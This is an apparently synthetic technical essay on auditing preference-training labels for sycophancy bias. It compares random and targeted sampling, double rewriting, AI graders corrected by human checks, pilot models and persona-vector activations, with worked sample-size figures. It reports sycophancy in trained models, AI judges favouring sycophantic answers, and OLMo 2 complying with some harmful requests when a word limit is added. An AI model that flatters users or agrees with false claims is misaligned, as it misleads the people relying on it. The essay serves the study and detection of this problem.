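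An audit could apply the margin only where the user needs correcting, but this makes mixed pairs scarcer. In HH-RLHF, where only 15% of pairs are mixed in this sense, finding 5,150 takes about 34,000 graded pairs. The developer also can't ignore the remaining data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that labels which rightly favour agreement with valid claims may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Separate margins for valid and invalid claims would not catch that, because the mistake is in how the model generalises.

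Another objection is that many datasets could never pass. At β = 0.01, a developer who allows the odds to double needs 515,000 mixed pairs for an 80% chance of passing unbiased labels. Grading every pair in a fixed dataset would not remove the grader's errors. The margin is 0.17 points, and a grader whose error rates on wins and losses differed by a third of a point would create a false bias of that size. No plausible grader has error rates that close, so a larger audit would not help.

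That is a reason to report that the labels cannot be certified for such strong optimisation, but a poor reason to loosen the margin, since the harm from a given bias stays the same. The developer can instead raise β, or subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with false claims, as Shapira and colleagues propose. They also conjecture that labels are less sycophantic when the judge did not write the prompt, which would make independent annotators a sensible choice for relabelling.

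An audit also needs fewer pairs than this to pass good labels. If annotators favour correction by 5 points when users are wrong, an audit with a 1.7-point margin needs only about 340 mixed pairs.

The most practical objection is that a developer could test the trained model instead. Training amplifies the bias, so the effect is easier to see in the model than in the labels. If a 1.7-point bias does raise agreement from 20% to 33%, about 170 answers from the model before preference training and 170 after it give an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Detecting the bias in the labels takes 6,500 mixed pairs. If training amplifies the bias less than the formula predicts, the label audit flags a bias that does little harm, while a test of the model still measures the behaviour the developer cares about.

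Testing the model has drawbacks too. It happens only after the developer has paid for at least a trial run of training, and it doesn't identify which labels caused a problem. It also detects only the forms of sycophancy that the benchmarks cover, and the three that Yang and colleagues used did not cover the form that rose most in OLMo 3.

A developer who will test the model thoroughly can therefore justify a looser margin for the labels and use the audit to catch large biases early. With a margin of 8.7 points, unbiased labels have an 80% chance of passing an audit of about 200 mixed pairs. Labels biased by half the margin need about 820 pairs for the same chance. The stricter margins make more sense for an organisation that publishes preference data for others, because it doesn't know what β they will use or whether they will test their models.

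## How can an audit find smaller biases without many more labels?

An auditor who chooses pairs well can find the same bias by reading a third as many pairs. A developer can also train a small model on the labels and test the model instead, since training enlarges the effect. The results of these shortcuts usually describe something narrower than the labels as a whole.

### Choosing pairs that carry evidence

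Detecting a 2-point bias requires 4,900 mixed pairs. To find that many, an auditor has to grade about 16,300 pairs if 30% are mixed, or about 32,700 if 15% are. Suppose an automated screen first selects pairs in which the user states a false or doubtful belief and the two answers treat it differently. If 90% of the selected pairs are actually mixed, the auditor has to grade about 5,400, which is a third of the first total and a sixth of the second.

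The screen may use the prompt and the answers, but not the label. An even split remains the right null hypothesis for any mixed pairs the auditor selects without knowing which answer won. A screen that used the labels could favor pairs in which the agreeing answer won, and so create a bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that pressure toward agreement is confined to certain kinds of conversation, so an audit that targets the right kinds can also need fewer mixed pairs. In Chatbot Arena, the bias after invalid moral or interpersonal claims was at least 11.7 points, which takes fewer than 150 mixed pairs to detect, compared with 250 for agreement in general. In Community Alignment, the labels leaned slightly against agreement after such claims, so an audit of only those conversations would miss the dataset's overall lean toward agreement.

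The auditor can still estimate the bias for the whole dataset by including some other pairs and weighting each group by its real share. Suppose false claims account for 10% of the mixed pairs, and the auditor gives them half of a sample of 5,000. The minimum detectable bias falls from 6.3 to 2.8 points for false claims but rises from 2.0 to 2.5 points for the whole dataset.

Comparisons between chat models give weaker support for curated prompts. Lee found that preferences varied about 1.5 times less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test questions, than on Chatbot Arena, and concluded that curation makes differences easier to detect. But the curated questions did not produce larger margins between models. The median margin was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena.

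### Rewriting answers to isolate agreement

Even well-chosen pairs differ in length, tone and much else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how a reward model responds to one attribute while the rest of the answer stays the same. Simply comparing an answer with a version that a language model has rewritten to add or remove the attribute doesn't isolate its effect, because the rewriter changes other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, so the comparison partly measures the effect of good spelling.

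Their solution is to rewrite twice. For an answer that corrects the user, the steps would be:

1. Rewrite the answer so that it agrees.
2. Rewrite the result so that it corrects the user again.
3. Compare the two rewrites and discard the original.

Both remaining versions have the rewriter's spelling and polish, so the effects of those changes cancel on average. Reber and colleagues prove that comparing the two versions gives an unbiased estimate, assuming the unintended changes are independent of the rewrite's direction and add the same amount to the reward whether or not the answer has the attribute.

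The researchers tested the method on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. One review with typos scored −7.6, and its first and second rewrites both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would therefore have wrongly attributed the effect of the typos to the vowel. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite method and a plain comparison of averages both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

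A reward model can score rewritten answers immediately, but a label audit needs people to judge them. The existing labels don't cover these answers, so the developer has to buy new labels from the same kind of annotators. AI judges are a poor substitute, since those that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic rewrites far more often than people did.

Collecting one judgement on each of many pairs is better than collecting several on each of a few. If three judges decide independently, a majority vote turns a 2-point bias into a 3-point one, but detecting it then takes about 2,200 pairs and 6,500 judgements. Single judgements on 4,900 different pairs detect the 2-point bias equally well.

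Matched pairs need new labels, but every pair is mixed, and the audit no longer needs the regression adjustment for overlapping features, which could double the number of pairs required. Matched answers are also closer in quality, so more of the choices depend on agreement. If the rewards of ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 1, a bias that leads labelers to choose the agreeing answer in 52% of ordinary mixed pairs would lead them to choose it in about 52.75% of matched pairs. Detecting that bias would take about 2,600 labels.

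Rewriting works better for praise and tone than for agreement with false claims. Turning agreement into correction makes a false answer true, so the two versions can't be equally accurate. It also usually adds an explanation, while the reverse rewrite removes one, so the change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite, which violates the first assumption. Annotators may also react differently to two nearly identical texts than to the varied answers in real data. Finally, new labels measure the preferences of the annotators who provide them, which may differ from the bias in the developer's existing labels.

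### Dividing the budget among kinds of claim

Lee proves that when the bias differs between types of prompt, no way of dividing an audit's judgements among the types beats proportional allocation by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In the proof, an adversary who knows the allocation puts all the bias into the type with the fewest judgements relative to its frequency. Any departure from proportional allocation leaves at least one type with less than its share of judgements.

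Lee shows that sampling in two stages can do better when a few types hold most of the bias. The auditor samples every type, keeps the 10% to 30% with the largest estimated biases and spends the rest of the budget on those. The final test uses only the second-stage judgements, because the selected types' first-stage estimates were high partly by chance.

Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of claim, with a 10-point bias in one and none in the others. Three designs give about an 80% chance of finding it:

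| Design | Mixed pairs needed |
|---|---|
| One test on all pairs together, where the bias averages 1 point | 19,600 |
| A separate test for each kind, corrected for ten tests | 3,300 |
| Two stages: 150 pairs of each kind, then about 325 more for the three most uneven | 2,500 |

Most of the saving comes from testing each kind of pair separately, which doesn't require changing the allocation. If all ten kinds had a 1-point bias instead, separate tests would need about 33,000 pairs of each kind, and the single pooled test would be far better.

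Lee's suggested minimum for the first stage, ten times the logarithm of the number of types, is too small for label audits. With ten types, the minimum is 23 pairs per type, which gives each estimate a standard error of about 10 points.

Lee also tried two-stage allocation on existing votes between models. On Chatbot Arena, where Lee grouped prompts by coarse features such as language, it did not raise the average power and sometimes lowered power. On MT-Bench, it raised the average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few of the 15 model pairs. A bias toward agreement is probably more concentrated than a general preference for one model, since it varied widely between kinds of claim on Arena. However, Lee's experiments did not test such a bias.

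### Correcting an AI grader with human checks

An AI grader can read every pair, but its mistakes may depend on which answer won. Prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a random sample of pairs that people grade as well:

corrected share = AI's share of wins − average of (AI verdict − human verdict)

A verdict is 1 if the agreeing answer won and 0 if it lost, and the average covers only the pairs that people checked. Suppose an AI grades 20,000 mixed pairs and finds that the agreeing answer won 53% of them. People check another 1,000 pairs, and the agreeing answer wins 535 of these by the AI's count and 515 by theirs, so the AI overstates the share by 2 points. The corrected share is 51%, which makes δ 1 point.

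*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of this estimate, which in a label audit becomes

p(1 − p)/n + (d − (θ − p)²)/m

Here n is the number of pairs that only the AI grades, m is the number that people also check, and d is the rate at which the AI and people disagree. The AI's expected share is p and the true share is θ. If the AI and people disagree on 10% of pairs, the standard error in the example is 1.06 points, compared with 1.58 for the 1,000 human verdicts alone. The minimum detectable bias falls from 4.4 to 3.0 points, the same as if people had graded about 2,200 pairs.

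More AI grading reduces only the first term. Even with unlimited AI grading, detecting a 2-point bias requires about 2,000 human checks. The formula of Lee, Zeng and colleagues requires 2,800 because it divides by a measure of the grader's accuracy, which increases the noise.

The gain depends heavily on how often the AI grader disagrees with the human verdicts. At a disagreement rate of 25%, the plain correction is no better than using the human verdicts alone, and above that rate it is worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) briefly describes a refinement called PPI++, which avoids this by adjusting how much the AI's verdicts count. At a disagreement rate of 10%, it would reduce the 2,000 checks to about 1,800. The three graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared disagreed with one another on well over a quarter of pairs, though some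 of those disagreements were about ties.

This correction works even if the AI's mistakes depend on the annotator's choice, unlike one that assumes random errors. But people must check a random sample. An auditor who sends them only the pairs that are hard for the AI needs one of the newer versions for adaptively collected labels. The method also treats the human verdicts as correct, so if the checkers mistake warmth for agreement, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake.

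### Training a small model as the test

At β = 0.1, the idealised formula predicts that a 2-point bias raises agreement with false claims from 20% to 36%. A developer could detect a rise of that size by training a cheap pilot model on the labels, then testing it and a comparison model on about 125 prompts each. A label audit needs 4,900 mixed pairs to find the same bias. If training raises agreement only to 23%, the test needs about 2,900 prompts per model, which is still affordable if an AI judge marks the answers.

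The comparison model should be a control trained on balanced labels. Comparing the pilot with its own starting point would mix the effect of the bias with the other effects of preference training. With 5,000 mixed pairs, of which agreement won 52%, the developer could make the control by flipping 100 of the 2,600 labels that favour agreement. This requires knowing which answers agree, so grading errors matter here too. Blank and colleagues instead reversed every label, which requires no grader but made their model much less accurate.

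Training runs on the same labels also differ by chance, for example because the pairs come in a different order. Suppose, for illustration, that this makes the rate of agreement vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Three runs of each model would be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 36%, but detecting a rise from 20% to 23% would take about 44 runs of each.

A pilot is also subject to the sampling error in the labels. At β = 0.1, a 2-point bias shifts the log-odds of agreeing by 0.8, and chance imbalance among 5,000 mixed pairs gives that shift a standard error of 0.28. The ratio is 2.8, the same as in a direct count of wins. A pilot can show how a particular dataset affects a model, but it is no better than a count for detecting bias in the annotators.

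Training on a small sample saves money but can hide the effect. In the experiments on OLMo 3, 10,000 pairs produced hardly any of the rise in sycophancy. Stronger optimisation may not compensate. When Blank and colleagues trained models on 25,000 pairs, every model with a low β and a high learning rate was less sycophantic than those trained with OLMo 3's usual settings.

Results from a small model also may not hold for a large one. Blank and colleagues, who trained only small models, cite earlier findings that larger ones are more sycophantic. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which larger models were more resistant. It also argues that a count of changed answers does not separate how far the user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. A small pilot model may change its answers more often because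 it holds them less firmly. A control model of the same size removes part of this problem, but the bias could still affect a larger model differently.

Later training can change the behaviour again. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from the reinforcement learning that followed DPO, so a pilot that stopped after DPO would not have shown it.

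Despite these drawbacks, a pilot can reveal a problem that is not visible in the pairs, such as OLMo 3's tendency to give in to objections.

### Comparing activations on chosen and rejected answers

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) use them to represent a character trait as a direction. To find the direction for sycophancy, v, researchers subtract the average activations for non-sycophantic answers from those for sycophantic ones. An auditor can then score a preference pair as

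v · [a(chosen) − a(rejected)]

where a is the average activation over an answer. A positive average over many pairs suggests that training would move the model toward sycophancy. For ordinary fine-tuning, which has no rejected answers, the persona-vector method compares each training answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt.

These scores reflect the size of the difference as well as its direction, so they can detect smaller differences than a count can. Yang and colleagues scored just under 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies with each of three models. The reply that Reddit users preferred had the higher sycophancy score in only 52.0% to 52.6% of pairs, which is not significant at that sample size. But the average difference in score was significant for all three models. A count would need roughly two to five times as many pairs to give equally strong evidence.

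The method is also cheap. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) used a similar technique to rank all 378,341 of OLMo 2's preference pairs for about $30, compared with $500 for an AI judge.

Cheap and sensitive scores are useful only if they predict behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri report that the persona-vector study found strong correlations between the scores of training data and later changes in the model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) tested the scores by removing high-scoring examples and retraining. They used four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. The scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions but were unreliable when the two differed greatly, as with the mathematical mistakes. The conclusions were broadly similar for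 sycophancy and for a trait the researchers called "evil". But the signal in a half-bad dataset is far stronger than that of a 2-point bias in preference labels.

The evidence for preference data is weak. In the results of Yang and colleagues, nearly equal scores went with changes in opposite directions:

| Model | Average score difference | Change in abandoning correct answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
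| SmolLM3 3B | +0.025 | −5.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.020 | +3.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | +0.021 | −5.8 |

The direction itself may be part of the problem. When the researchers added it to the activations, sycophancy rose by more than 20 points on a 100-point scale in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 but by only 0.8 points in OLMo 3, which is within the margin of error. Blank and colleagues also got a different result when they used a judge to read the answers in OLMo 3's preference data. The judge rated chosen answers less agreeable than rejected ones by 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the pairs that Xiao and Aranguri's technique ranked highest did not reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3.

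An audit before training also can't take directions from the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet. Yang and colleagues took their main directions from finished models, then repeated the analysis with directions from the base models. For OLMo 3, the two directions gave nearly the same ranking of the training datasets (a correlation of 0.91), but for Tülu 3 the rankings were almost unrelated (0.18).

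Xiao and Aranguri's technique starts from the difference between a model's answers before and after training, so it would fit best after a pilot. In OLMo 2, it showed that the model complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit, a fault nobody had specified in advance. Reversing the labels on the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced this behavior by 78%.

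### What each method can find

The table gives the smallest bias that each method finds with 80% power for the effort shown, under the assumptions used above.

| Method | Effort | Bias it can find | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 5,000 graded pairs, 30% mixed | 3.6 points | Opposite biases that cancel out |
| Targeted sample | 5,000 graded pairs, 90% mixed | 2.1 points | Prompts outside the target |
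| Rewritten pairs | 5,000 fresh labels | 2.0 points in matched pairs, equivalent to about 1.4 in ordinary mixed pairs | The lean of the existing labels, and features that rewriting removes |
| Two-stage allocation | 2,500 mixed pairs | 10 points in one of ten kinds of claim | A small bias spread over every kind |
| Corrected AI grader | 1,000 human checks and 20,000 AI-graded mixed pairs | 3.0 points | Mistakes that the human checkers make |
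| Pilot model | 125 test prompts per model and about three runs each | 2 points, if training at β = 0.1 reaches the optimum | Behaviour outside the tests, larger models and later training |
| Activations | Scores for about 1,000 pairs | A small average difference, with no known conversion to δ | Whether the direction measures agreement and predicts behaviour |
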